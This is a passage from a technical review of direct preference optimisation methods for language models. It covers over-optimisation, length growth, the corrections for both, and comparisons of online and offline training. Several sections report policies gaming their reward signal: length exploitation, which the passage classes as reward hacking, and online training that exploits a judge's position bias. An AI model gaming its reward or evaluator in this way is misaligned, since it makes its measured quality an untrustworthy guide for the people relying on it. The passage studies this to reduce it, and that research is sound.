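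| Policy | Probability of safe response | Probability of overrated response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.005 | 0.26 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.401 | 0.596 | 0.20 |
| DPO, β = 0.22 | 0.834 | 0.081 | 0.42 |
| $\chi$PO, β = 0.1 | 0.934 | 0.029 | 0.47 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO ends up worse than the reference policy. A larger $\beta$ prevents most of this loss, so a well-tuned DPO is not far behind $\chi$PO on a problem of this size. The gap matters more as the dataset grows, because DPO's shortfall shrinks exponentially more slowly than $\chi$PO's, even with the best $\beta$ for each.

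$\chi$PO's general guarantee is that, with $n$ pairs and a suitable $\beta$, it falls short of any chosen policy $\pi^*$ by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}/n}$. It therefore does about as well as the best policy the data cover. DPO's corresponding bound depends on the worst-covered policy the network could represent. $\chi$PO's guarantee assumes that the pairs came from the reference policy, that the Bradley-Terry model holds with bounded rewards, and that the network can represent the ideal regularised policy. The constant in its bound also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

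$\chi$PO may also have a practical weakness, because it treats a pair of answers nearly as DPO does when the probabilities of both fall far below the reference's. For each answer, $z$ is then close to zero and $\phi(z)$ is almost exactly $\log z$.

### An added supervised loss

A simpler remedy rewards the policy for keeping the preferred answers likely:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

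In the three-response example, A and B each won once, so the added term is $0.69\lambda$ for the policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) and $4.61\lambda$ for (0.01, 0.01, 0.98). This breaks the tie, and the policy that puts little probability on either labelled response now has the higher loss.

Several groups proposed this combination and proved guarantees like $\chi$PO's for a close variant, in which the supervised answers come from the reference policy. These proofs assume that the set of possible policies is convex, meaning that if the network can represent two policies, it can also represent any mixture of them. Language models do not satisfy this assumption, and Huang and colleagues prove that the guarantee fails without it. The added supervised loss helps keep the preferred answers probable but does not control where the rest of the probability goes. In Razin and colleagues' experiment it prevented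 the fall in refusals, though filtering the pairs raised refusals by more.

### Distilling a reward model into the policy

Fisch and colleagues bring back an explicit reward model without bringing back reinforcement learning. They train it on the comparisons, score the responses once in advance, and fit the policy's implicit reward to the difference in scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2) - \beta h_\pi(x,y_1) + \beta h_\pi(x,y_2)\big)^2\Big]$$

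Here $\hat r$ is the reward model and $h_\pi$ is the log-ratio, as before. If one rater prefers A to B, DPO keeps widening the gap between them indefinitely. A reward model that generalises from many pairs might put the gap at 1.5 points, and distillation stops widening it there. The responses used for distillation also need no preference labels, so a developer can add as many as the reward model can score.

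They prove that on a sufficiently diverse set of responses, minimising this loss is equivalent to solving the usual KL-regularised objective. This guarantee covers only optimisation, so the policy still inherits the reward model's mistakes, including any bias towards long answers. To hedge against these mistakes, a pessimistic version maximises the policy's worst-case improvement across a family of plausible reward models, which amounts to adding another KL term to the loss.

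In the experiments, distillation performed about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data, with the pessimistic version doing particularly well. The gain thus depends on the comparisons having a flaw that one or more reward models can partly correct.

### Importance sampling

The squared term in a direct loss restrains a policy in the same way as a KL penalty only while the policy writes answers like those in the dataset. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, try to restore the missing restraint by reweighting the fixed data. They multiply each pair's loss by

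$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

so that pairs count in proportion to how often the current policy would write them. If the reference policy wrote the pairs and can write everything the current policy can, the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the online DPO loss. Individual weights can be enormous, so they cap them, accepting some bias in exchange for stability.

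The weights tend to become very small over long answers. If training makes each token 2% less likely on average, a pair of 100-token answers has a weight of $0.98^{200} \approx 0.02$ and hardly affects the policy any more. The average weight did fall during training, so Nguyen and colleagues describe the effect as a form of early stopping. Reweighting offline pairs needs no held-out test to choose the stopping point, but it can't supply labels for the new answers that the policy has begun to write, so it imitates online training only where the old and new answers overlap.

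One experiment tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on Reddit summaries, using a gold reward model to provide the labels and calculate win rates. At $\beta = 0.01$, DPO, DPO with an added supervised loss, and length-regularised DPO all over-optimised, peaking after 30% to 40% of the data. The importance-weighted policy improved or held steady over two passes through the data, and its KL divergence settled at about 30 nats. Of the older remedies, only $\chi$PO also avoided over-optimisation.

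On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 judged the weighted method's answers better than the dataset's preferred answers in 74.0% of comparisons, against 71.1% for DPO, 67.2% for $\chi$PO and 66.5% for the added supervised loss. The ranking changed on AlpacaEval, where $\chi$PO had a win rate of 6.9%, the weighted method 6.3% and DPO 5.8%.

### Robust rewards and changing labels

Developers often train on comparisons of answers written by other models, a case $\chi$PO's guarantee does not cover. Rashidinejad and Tian study this case and distinguish two errors that sparse data can cause. Training may promote a poor answer that won a rare comparison by luck, or suppress a good answer that lost one, even if the original policy often produced that good answer. Such luck is common, since an answer whose reward is one point lower still wins 27% of comparisons.

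They construct small problems in which DPO, IPO and $\chi$PO make each of these errors with a probability of at least about 10%, even when the best policy is close to the reference. For $\chi$PO, and in one case IPO, the proof covers only lower values of the regularisation coefficient. Adding a supervised loss does not prevent good answers from being suppressed.

Their first remedy, POWER, looks for a policy that does well under the least favourable reward consistent with the data. In the practical version, training maximises

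$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left(\frac{\log\pi(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log\pi(y_l)}{|y_l|} + \frac{1}{|y_w|} - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\right)\right)\right] + \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\log\pi(y_w)}{|y_w|}\right]$$

where $|y|$ is the answer's length and $\eta$ sets the weight of a supervised term. The reference policy does not appear. POWER competes with the best policy that the data cover, with a shortfall proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ pairs, assuming bounded rewards and a function class that contains the true one. It protects against promoting lucky bad answers but still suppresses unlucky good ones.

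The full method, POWER-DL, therefore updates each pair's label during training, starting at 1 and moving it at each step towards the value at which the pair would no longer change the policy. If a comparison is rare, its label reaches that value before the policy has moved far, so the policy stays near its starting preference, whereas a frequent comparison changes the policy before its label gets there. The proof defines rarity by how often two particular responses are compared, but in most language datasets nearly every pair occurs once. How well the argument applies to these datasets depends on how the network generalises between similar pairs, which the theorem does not address.

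Rashidinejad and Tian tested these methods on Llama 3 8B with two sets of prompts, HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback. For each set they used either existing answers from other models or answers sampled from the starting model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

| | HelpSteer2, existing answers | HelpSteer2, own answers | UltraFeedback, existing answers | UltraFeedback, own answers |
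|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.0 | 33.4 | 4.8 | 33.4 |
| DPO | 18.5 | 40.9 | 22.5 | 44.2 |
| IPO | 20.1 | 43.0 | 10.6 | 36.6 |
| DPO with supervised loss | 18.3 | 39.9 | 19.1 | 46.0 |
| $\chi$PO | 11.1 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 44.3 |
| POWER | 29.6 | 43.5 | 23.7 | 46.9 |
| POWER-DL | 31.5 | 47.2 | 27.0 | 49.0 |

POWER-DL scored highest in every column. It beat DPO by 13 points where the dataset was small and the answers did not come from the model being trained, and by 4.5 to 6.3 points in the other three columns. Some of this lead probably has little to do with robustness, because SimPO, which also divides by answer length and drops the reference policy, scored 25.4 in the first column without any protection against sparse data. POWER-DL also maintained or improved accuracy on grade-school mathematics, where SimPO sometimes caused a large drop.

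Consistent with its assumptions, $\chi$PO did slightly better than DPO when the starting model wrote the answers and much worse when other models did. IPO, which had controlled KL best in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, trailed DPO by 12 points on existing UltraFeedback answers and by 8 on the model's own. Regularisation that prevents over-optimisation can also stop a policy from learning all it could from the data.

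Final benchmark scores like these don't show whether a method delayed the decline or just reached a higher peak. Nguyen and colleagues measured how win rate changed with KL, but for a 3-billion-parameter model. In Rafailov and colleagues' runs, the larger models over-optimised less, so the gains from these remedies may be smaller for models well above 8 billion parameters.

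## Length growth in DPO and the corrections for it

DPO's implicit reward is a sum over an answer's tokens:

$$\beta\, h_\pi(x,y) = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Suppose training has made every token in two answers about 2% more probable, a log-ratio of 0.02 nats per token. The total log-ratio is then 2 nats for a 100-token answer and 4 for a 200-token answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, their implicit rewards are 0.2 and 0.4, so the policy predicts a 55% chance that a rater prefers the longer one, even though training raised the probability of every token in both answers by the same proportion.

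The sum can also favour the shorter answer. If every token has become 2% less probable, the shorter answer's reward is −0.2 and the longer one's is −0.4. Because the sum magnifies small per-token changes in proportion to length, length is an easy feature to learn during training, whether the labels favour longer or shorter answers. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang et al., 2024) classes length exploitation as reward hacking under both explicit and implicit rewards.

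### Answers twice as long as the training data

Park and colleagues were the first to study this growth under DPO. They trained Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons and on the Reddit summaries, then sampled answers to 256 held-out prompts. In both datasets, the preferred answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. The DPO models' answers were about twice as long on average, and a lower $\beta$ made them longer still.

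In one dialogue, a user asked whether anyone can drive a rental truck. Before DPO, the model answered "No." After DPO, it wrote a rambling paragraph that suggested buying the driver's manual from Amazon and claimed that renting was better for the environment.

Park and colleagues found little or no correlation between the implicit reward and length on answers from the dataset, but on the policies' own answers, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in reward. They conclude that length growth in DPO, as in RLHF, comes from the reward's behaviour outside its training data.

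The regression is weaker evidence of length exploitation than it appears. On a policy's own answers, the average log-ratio is its KL divergence from the reference, which is never negative and accumulates token by token. Suppose that once every 20 tokens the reference picks evenly between two equivalent phrasings, and training only makes the policy always pick the same one. The log-ratio then rises by 0.69 nats at each choice, so length explains all the variance in the implicit reward even though the policy has no preference for long answers. The doubling in length is stronger evidence of exploitation.

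### A length penalty inside the loss

The correction that Park and colleagues propose, R-DPO, changes the objective from which DPO is derived. It subtracts $\alpha$ from the reward for every token:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The derivation goes through as before with $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$ in place of $r(x,y)$. Solving for the reward gives

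$$r(x,y) = \beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \alpha|y| + \beta\log Z(x)$$

and putting this into the Bradley-Terry model gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta h_\pi(x,y_w) - \beta h_\pi(x,y_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

The added term accounts for some of the raters' preference for length, so the policy's log-ratios need to account only for the rest. The two-output reward model in *ODIN* does much the same for an explicit reward. R-DPO's ideal policy is DPO's with an answer's probability multiplied by $e^{-\alpha/\beta}$ for each token, before normalisation. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, 20 extra tokens reduce an answer's probability relative to a shorter one by a factor of about seven.

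The term changes the weight of each pair in training. The table gives this weight at the first step, when the policy still equals the reference.

| α | Preferred answer 20 tokens longer | Equal lengths | Preferred answer 20 tokens shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | 0.450 | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| 0.05 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.731 |
| 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.500 | 0.99995 |

These numbers help to resolve an inconsistency in the paper's values of $\alpha$. For summaries, the paper gives 0.05 in one experiment, 0.2 and 0.5 in another, and 0.02 and 0.05 in an appendix. At 0.5, a pair whose preferred summary is 20 tokens longer would have almost no influence at the start of training, so the smaller values are probably correct. For dialogue, most experiments use 0.005 and 0.01, but one on training progress lists 0.1, which may be another error.

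### What the penalty gained

With the length penalty, answers were only slightly longer than before DPO. The R-DPO model's answer to the rental truck question was two sentences long, but it included a requirement of 2.5 years of driving experience that was probably fabricated.

Park and colleagues report their largest gains when comparing policies of similar average length. Penalised policies trained with $\beta = 0.05$ wrote answers about as long as unpenalised ones trained with $\beta = 0.5$. When GPT-4 judged the answers against the dataset's preferred ones, the penalised policies' win rates were higher by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. The penalised policies also had a larger KL divergence from the reference policy, so they had changed more in ways other than length. Some of the gain may come from the lower $\beta$ rather than the penalty, since the comparison changes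 both.

A comparison on dialogue, with $\beta$ at 0.1 in both runs, better isolates the effect of the penalty. Ordinary DPO almost doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of an epoch. Its win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept rising. The penalised run improved throughout two epochs and finished with a higher win rate, answers about half as long, and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO quickly learned the feature that GPT-4 favours and then failed to learn subtler ones.

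DPO does not always double answer length. On UltraFeedback, it lengthened the answers of Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model, only from 252 tokens to 276. The penalty reduced the length to 269 tokens and left the benchmark score almost unchanged.

### Why the penalty is not enough

Rafailov and colleagues tested R-DPO on the Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The penalised policy still over-optimised, perhaps more severely than the ordinary one, so length alone does not explain over-optimisation in DPO. The penalised policy also had a lower win rate at small KL divergences, but it did better once they corrected for length.

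They also regressed the log-ratio on length for policies of different sizes. Length explained more of the variance for the 1-billion-parameter policy than for the larger ones, and more at small KL divergences than at large ones. They hypothesise that a policy relies on the simplest features when it has little capacity or is kept close to the reference model. These regressions also used the policies' own answers, so some correlation was inevitable, but that alone doesn't explain why the correlation was strongest for the smallest policy.

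In their 2026 review of published corrections, Lamparth and colleagues re-examined the figures in the R-DPO paper and found that length still explained 19% to 37% of the variance in implicit reward on the policies' own answers in 11 of 12 settings with the length penalty. The penalty acts on differences in length between the dataset's answers, and offline training doesn't measure the length of the policy's own answers.

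The win rate on summaries also fell at $\beta = 0.05$, from about 0.56 without the penalty to 0.45 and 0.44 with the two penalties. Park and colleagues called the decrease statistically insignificant, but with 256 prompts a fall of 11 points is about 2.5 standard errors. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the fall could still reflect variation between runs. Shorter summaries may also have won less often because they covered less of each post, or because GPT-4 favours length.

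A larger replication had similar results. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues (2025) applied R-DPO to Llama 2 70B and got shorter answers, but the length-controlled win rate was flat or lower.

### Dividing by length

Another approach is to replace the token sum with an average. SimPO (simple preference optimisation), which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, does this and also drops the reference policy:

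$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

The constant $\gamma$ is a head start for the rejected answer that the preferred answer has to overcome. *DPO Unchained* (2025) compares it to the home advantage in statistical models of paired comparisons.

Length-normalised DPO (LN-DPO) keeps the reference policy and divides each log-ratio by the answer's length. In the opening example, both answers would then have an implicit reward of $0.02\beta$. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) attributes the method to Ahrabian and colleagues and describes its answers as more concise and its training as more stable. *Limite 1B*, a technical report from November 2026, describes training with LN-DPO so that length would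 not contribute to the reward gap.

*Limite 1B* sets $\beta$ to 5, far above the usual 0.1, because dividing by length makes the rewards much smaller. Divided by length, a $\beta$ of 5 comes to 0.1 per token for a 50-token answer, the same as in ordinary DPO, but only 0.01 for a 500-token answer. Normalisation can therefore weaken the restraint on long answers unless $\beta$ is raised to compensate. It also makes the gradient on each token smaller in long answers, as dividing by length does in GRPO.

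*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) also notes that normalisation effectively lowers $\beta$. Its method weights tokens by attention, and adding length normalisation significantly worsened its results on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a regularisation term to length-normalised DPO. This raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 20.2% to 22.1% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 28.5% to 29.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. Both gains are small, but they fit the view that normalised losses need more regularisation.

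*Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the problem to the original derivation of DPO. It defines a more general loss with an adjustable measure of length and shows that ordinary DPO is the special case in which every answer counts as having length one, however many tokens it has.

### Comparing equal numbers of tokens

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, keep the sum but take it over equally many tokens. For each pair, their method, SamPO, finds the length of the shorter answer and draws that many tokens at random from the longer one:

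$$m = \beta\sum_{t\in S_w}\log\frac{\pi(y_{w,t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t})} - \beta\sum_{t\in S_l}\log\frac{\pi(y_{l,t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t})}, \qquad |S_w| = |S_l| = \min(|y_w|, |y_l|)$$

In the opening example, SamPO would sample 100 tokens from the 200-token answer, and both totals would be 2 nats. On average, the margin equals the difference between the two per-token averages, multiplied by $\beta$ and the length of the shorter answer. SamPO therefore differs from averaging mainly in its scale and random selection of tokens. Lu and colleagues argue that averaging loses the variation among tokens. Their averaged version, rescaled by the mean length of the two answers, had a length-controlled win rate of 14.5% on the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model, compared with 17.6% for SamPO.

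They also tested whether the sum itself does harm. They trained Tulu 2 separately on two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The preferred answer was always longer in one set and always shorter in the other.

| | Average of five benchmarks | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 49.7 | 37.2 |
| Preferred answer longer, DPO | 51.0 | 37.9 |
| Preferred answer longer, SamPO | 50.8 | 38.0 |
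| Preferred answer shorter, DPO | 40.6 | 6.0 |
| Preferred answer shorter, SamPO | 49.7 | 33.9 |

When the preferred answers were always shorter, ordinary DPO nearly destroyed the model's ability to follow instructions, and SamPO prevented most of the damage by equalising the number of tokens. When the preferred answers were always longer, SamPO hardly changed the instruction-following scores. The experiment is good evidence that summing over tokens can turn a consistent difference in length into a large change in behaviour. It is less direct evidence about verbosity, because the harm came from pairs that favoured short answers.

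Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, take a middle course with LD-DPO. Tokens up to the length of the shorter answer, $\ell$, count in full, and later tokens in the longer answer count at a reduced rate $\omega$:

$$\log\hat\pi(y\mid x) = \sum_{t\le\ell}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) + \omega\sum_{t>\ell}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Setting $\omega = 1$ gives ordinary DPO, and $\omega = 0$ ignores the text beyond the shorter answer's length. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, answers became much shorter as $\omega$ fell from 1 to 0.5. Below 0.5 they shortened only a little more and quality declined, so the extra text contained some useful information about why raters preferred one answer.

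The best value of $\omega$ was 0.3 for Llama 2 13B Chat, 0.5 for Llama 3 8B Instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2 7B Instruct. Liu and colleagues infer that more capable models are less sensitive to length. This fits what Rafailov and colleagues found across sizes of Pythia, but Liu's three models come from different families and can't establish a trend.

### Why would the loss favour length?

The theoretical accounts behind SamPO and LD-DPO are less convincing than the experiments. Lu and colleagues argue that a longer preferred answer contributes more to the gradient because it inflates the margin, but in DPO a larger margin reduces a pair's weight. The longer answer does supply more tokens to the gradient, and which effect dominates depends on the pair.

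Liu and colleagues differentiate the loss with respect to the two answers' probabilities. The ratio of the derivatives is

$$\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi(y_w)}{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi(y_l)}\right| = \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi(y_w)}$$

Longer answers usually have far lower probabilities, so the DPO loss has a much larger derivative with respect to the longer answer's probability, and training appears to act mostly on that answer. The two derivatives are the same size when taken with respect to log probabilities. Both calculations give the same update to the network's parameters, so the ratio between the derivatives with respect to probability does not by itself show that training favours length.

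They also attribute verbosity mainly to raising the probability of long preferred answers. Applying LD-DPO to the preferred answers alone reduced the average length on AlpacaEval from 393 tokens to 352, while applying it to the rejected answers alone reduced it to 351. Both halves of the loss therefore seem to matter about equally.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives a simpler explanation, that DPO's gradient encourages verbosity if the preferred answers are systematically longer. This explains why outputs get longer, but not why a difference of a few tokens in the data doubles their length.

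### How the corrections compare

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on UltraFeedback with six starting models. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval and the average number of tokens for four of them.

| | Llama 2 13B Chat | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Qwen2 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 23.5%, 452 | 8.4%, 167 | 38.3%, 326 | 34.1%, 373 |
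| DPO | 25.5%, 487 | 12.6%, 235 | 40.2%, 393 | 35.6%, 437 |
| R-DPO | 26.3%, 461 | 12.2%, 155 | 41.1%, 318 | 38.9%, 365 |
| SimPO | 26.4%, 471 | 10.0%, 194 | 39.1%, 374 | 35.1%, 430 |
| SamPO | 26.1%, 484 | 14.6%, 200 | 40.8%, 368 | 37.1%, 399 |
| LD-DPO | 28.2%, 449 | 16.8%, 144 | 44.0%, 308 | 40.9%, 356 |

DPO lengthened answers by 8% to 41% in these four cases, much less than the doubling in the Pythia experiments. R-DPO controlled length well and usually had a slightly higher win rate than DPO. LD-DPO had the highest win rate in all six settings, and its answers were slightly shorter than the starting model's in the four shown here.

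The comparison is probably biased towards LD-DPO, because Liu and colleagues tried ten values of $\omega$ and identified the best one from the benchmark results, but list only one setting each for R-DPO and SimPO.

SimPO's results vary the most between studies. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, SimPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 31.3% on Llama 3 8B Instruct, close to SamPO's 32.0% and well above DPO's 23.2%. On Tulu 2 it scored 7.8%, below the model's 10.0% before preference training, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics dropped from 40.6% to 29.6%. Rashidinejad and Tian had found that SimPO did much better than DPO on their smaller dataset. Much of this variation may come from tuning, because SimPO's loss has no reference policy and so depends heavily on its other settings to limit drift.

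SimPO can also shorten answers too much. On Anthropic's dialogue data, Lu and colleagues found that a Pythia model trained with SimPO averaged 15 tokens per answer, compared with 250 for DPO and 113 for SamPO. When the dataset's preferred reply was "I'll give you the links.", the SimPO model answered "Sure!" GPT-4 still judged its answers better than those of the model before preference training 79% of the time, so a high win rate doesn't rule out answers that are too short to be useful. On summaries, where missing content is easier to notice, the SimPO model won only 33% of comparisons.

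Most of these results depend on language-model judges, but SamPO also has some support from human evaluation. Lu and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model on about 480,000 pairs and had 30 annotators mark answers as acceptable or incorrect. The average share of acceptable answers was 70.0% before preference training, 72.0% after DPO and 78.2% after SamPO. The largest gain over DPO was on logical reasoning, from 73.3% to 83.6%. These figures show better answers overall, but they don't separate the effect of shorter answers from other effects of the changed loss.

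Lamparth and colleagues judge that the published evidence for SimPO and SamPO does not show that the length correction itself improved quality. They have similar doubts about LMPO, a reference-free method from Li and colleagues (2025), because its largest gain came with its longest answers on a benchmark that does not control for length.

### Labels that favour long or short answers

Recent developers have often found length bias in the preference labels, which changing the loss does not correct. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that preference-data pipelines often promote overly verbose answers, and its developers reduced the length bias in their pairs before running DPO.

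*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) reports that its reward model was biased towards verbose answers. DPO raised Qwen3-8B's score on a Russian version of Arena-Hard from 54 to 85, while the average answer grew to 2,064 tokens. The paper gives the starting length as 1,388 tokens in the text and 1,116 in a table, so answers grew by either 49% or 85%. The developers eventually chose GRPO with penalties on both length and KL divergence. It scored 86.0 with answers of 1,220 tokens, compared with 85.6 and 2,010 tokens for DPO.

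DPO shortens answers when the labels favour brevity. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) used DPO to make a model's writing sound less artificial, with a language model as judge. The judge chose the shorter answer in 68% of the pairs on which its verdicts agreed. After training on 240 pairs, the model wrote a median of 75 characters when prompted for about 300.

Balancing lengths across the whole dataset did not help. Training on pairs whose answers differed by no more than 30 characters still produced short text, because colloquial writing tends to be brief. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen answers raised the median length to 156 characters. A heavier supervised loss raised it to 173 but removed the style the training was meant to teach.

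*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) found a similar collapse when teaching a model new facts. The chosen answers followed a short template, and the rejected ones were long and free-form. The model's answers averaged 28 words before preference training, 15 after DPO, and two after SamPO, which left only the bare answer. SamPO equalises the number of tokens, which removes the sum's dependence on length, but the policy can still learn from every pair that the preferred answer stops early.

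## Online and offline methods compared

Experimenters can test whether offline training is less prone to over-optimisation than online training by measuring whether true quality eventually falls, how much it rises per nat of KL divergence, how high it peaks, and how much answers lengthen. The methods may rank differently on each measure. For instance, a method that learns very little will never fall far from its peak quality, but that isn't a reason to choose it.

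### The same loss on fixed and fresh data

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) made the cleanest comparison in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained every policy with the IPO loss and changed only the source of the responses, which separates the effect of fresh data from that of the algorithm. They left out PPO because it has no natural offline version.

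For each of four datasets, a gold preference model with 11 billion parameters was trained on the original labels and then relabelled all the pairs. A preference model reads two responses together and predicts which is better, instead of scoring each one separately. Offline training used the relabelled pairs directly. For online training, a preference model with 770 million parameters first learned from the same pairs, then labelled new pairs that the policy generated as it trained. The gold model judged the policies, which also had 770 million parameters, on 2,048 prompts against a strong fixed opponent, a policy trained online with the gold model's labels.

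With both online and offline training, win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Online training generally had a higher win rate at a given KL, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. Its lead was larger on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues than on Chatbot Arena conversations and Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues. KL is a poor measure for comparing algorithms, but using the same loss throughout partly addresses this problem, and the difference in peak win rates doesn't depend on KL.

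The search for good settings favoured offline methods. Tang and colleagues pooled offline runs with three learning rates, three regularisation strengths and either 4,000 or 20,000 steps, but used only one configuration for online training, though that configuration came partly from earlier work that had tuned it on the summaries.

In most reinforcement learning, an online learner benefits from observing the true reward of whatever it tries. Here it received only predictions from the smaller preference model, which was trained on the same pairs as the offline policy, so the online advantage is less obvious.

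Online training also readily exploited a position bias in its judge when the judge evaluated each pair in only one order. The preference models slightly favoured one of the two positions, even though the researchers had randomised the order when training them. The researchers therefore had the judge evaluate every pair in both orders. An offline run uses no judge during training, so it can't exploit one in this way.

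### Five possible explanations

One natural explanation is that online training covers a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and used them as a fixed dataset. An offline policy trained on these pairs in their original order repeated the online run almost exactly, because it made the same updates. When they shuffled the pairs, offline training did little better than on the original dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came much closer to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm. The order therefore seems to matter because it keeps the training pairs close to the responses the policy is currently generating.

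The original responses might also have been too poor to learn from. To test this, the researchers had the final online policies write new pairs and the gold model label them. Offline training on these stronger responses hardly improved the starting policy, even over 20,000 steps. The researchers think this conflicts with the theory of IPO, which predicts that the ideal offline policy improves on whichever policy wrote the data. But that prediction assumes that the data could contain any response, and a single well-trained policy writes only a narrow range. The predicted improvement is also net of the KL penalty, so the ideal policy could stay near the reference and still perform worse than the policy that wrote the data.

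The separate preference model was a better classifier than an offline policy of the same size, but this does not seem to explain why online training did better. On the training pairs, the preference model predicted the gold model's choices with roughly 70% to 90% accuracy, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. Among the offline runs, however, accuracy had little relation to win rate, as Rafailov and colleagues also found for DPO and SLiC. The online policies wrote better answers even though they ranked the original pairs no better than chance. The preference models became less accurate as the online policies moved away from the original data, which helps to explain why online training over-optimised too.

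Tang and colleagues tested whether the loss caused the gap by replacing IPO with supervised training on the better response in each pair. Online training still did better on two of three datasets, but there was little difference on Chatbot Arena. With this loss, the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. Coverage can therefore explain the gap under a supervised loss, but not under one that also lowers the probability of rejected responses. A plausible reason is that lowering their probability helps only if the policy still generates similar responses.

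Larger policies did not remove the gap. Policies with 3 billion parameters and the same small preference model reached higher peaks at a similar KL. As policies grew to 11 billion parameters, the gap between the best offline and online results narrowed slowly, and it is unclear whether it would ever close.

Offline training did improve when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy. Pairing the starting policy's responses with those of an online policy at 800 steps gave better results than pairing responses from online policies at 800 and 4,000 steps, even though the 4,000-step policy was the strongest of the three. The original dataset was hard to beat, probably because the starting policy had already learned to imitate its responses.

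All of these models are small and old by current standards. The gold model also learned from human labels, which may favour long answers, so its scores could partly reflect length rather than quality. The paper doesn't report answer lengths, so it is impossible to tell how much of the online lead came from longer answers. The supervised stage before preference training used a target length of 128 tokens, so the policies may have had less room to lengthen their answers than those in later chat experiments.

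### What the data must cover

A theoretical account of the online advantage starts from coverage, meaning how well a dataset represents the responses that a policy might write. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, assume that the reference policy wrote the data. They measure coverage of another policy $\pi$ by the smallest $C$ that satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and response } y$$

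Global coverage requires the same bound $C$ to hold for every policy, including one that always produces the same unlikely response. If the reference gives each token of some 100-token answer a probability of one half, $C$ must be at least $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Local coverage requires the bound to hold only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO need global coverage to guarantee the best policy, whereas local coverage is enough for reinforcement learning with a reward model and a KL penalty. This is because online training applies the KL penalty to the policy's own responses. If a policy gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under the reference model, the KL is infinite, so the penalty rules out that policy. DPO has no such check on responses outside the dataset, as in the earlier three-response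 example.

A policy can stay close to the reference in KL and yet favour a response that the reference almost never writes, which was also the argument for $\chi$PO. Closeness in KL therefore doesn't guarantee local coverage, so Song and colleagues assume that $C$ stays reasonably small within the allowed KL.

Their practical method, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), adds the missing KL term to DPO:

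$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

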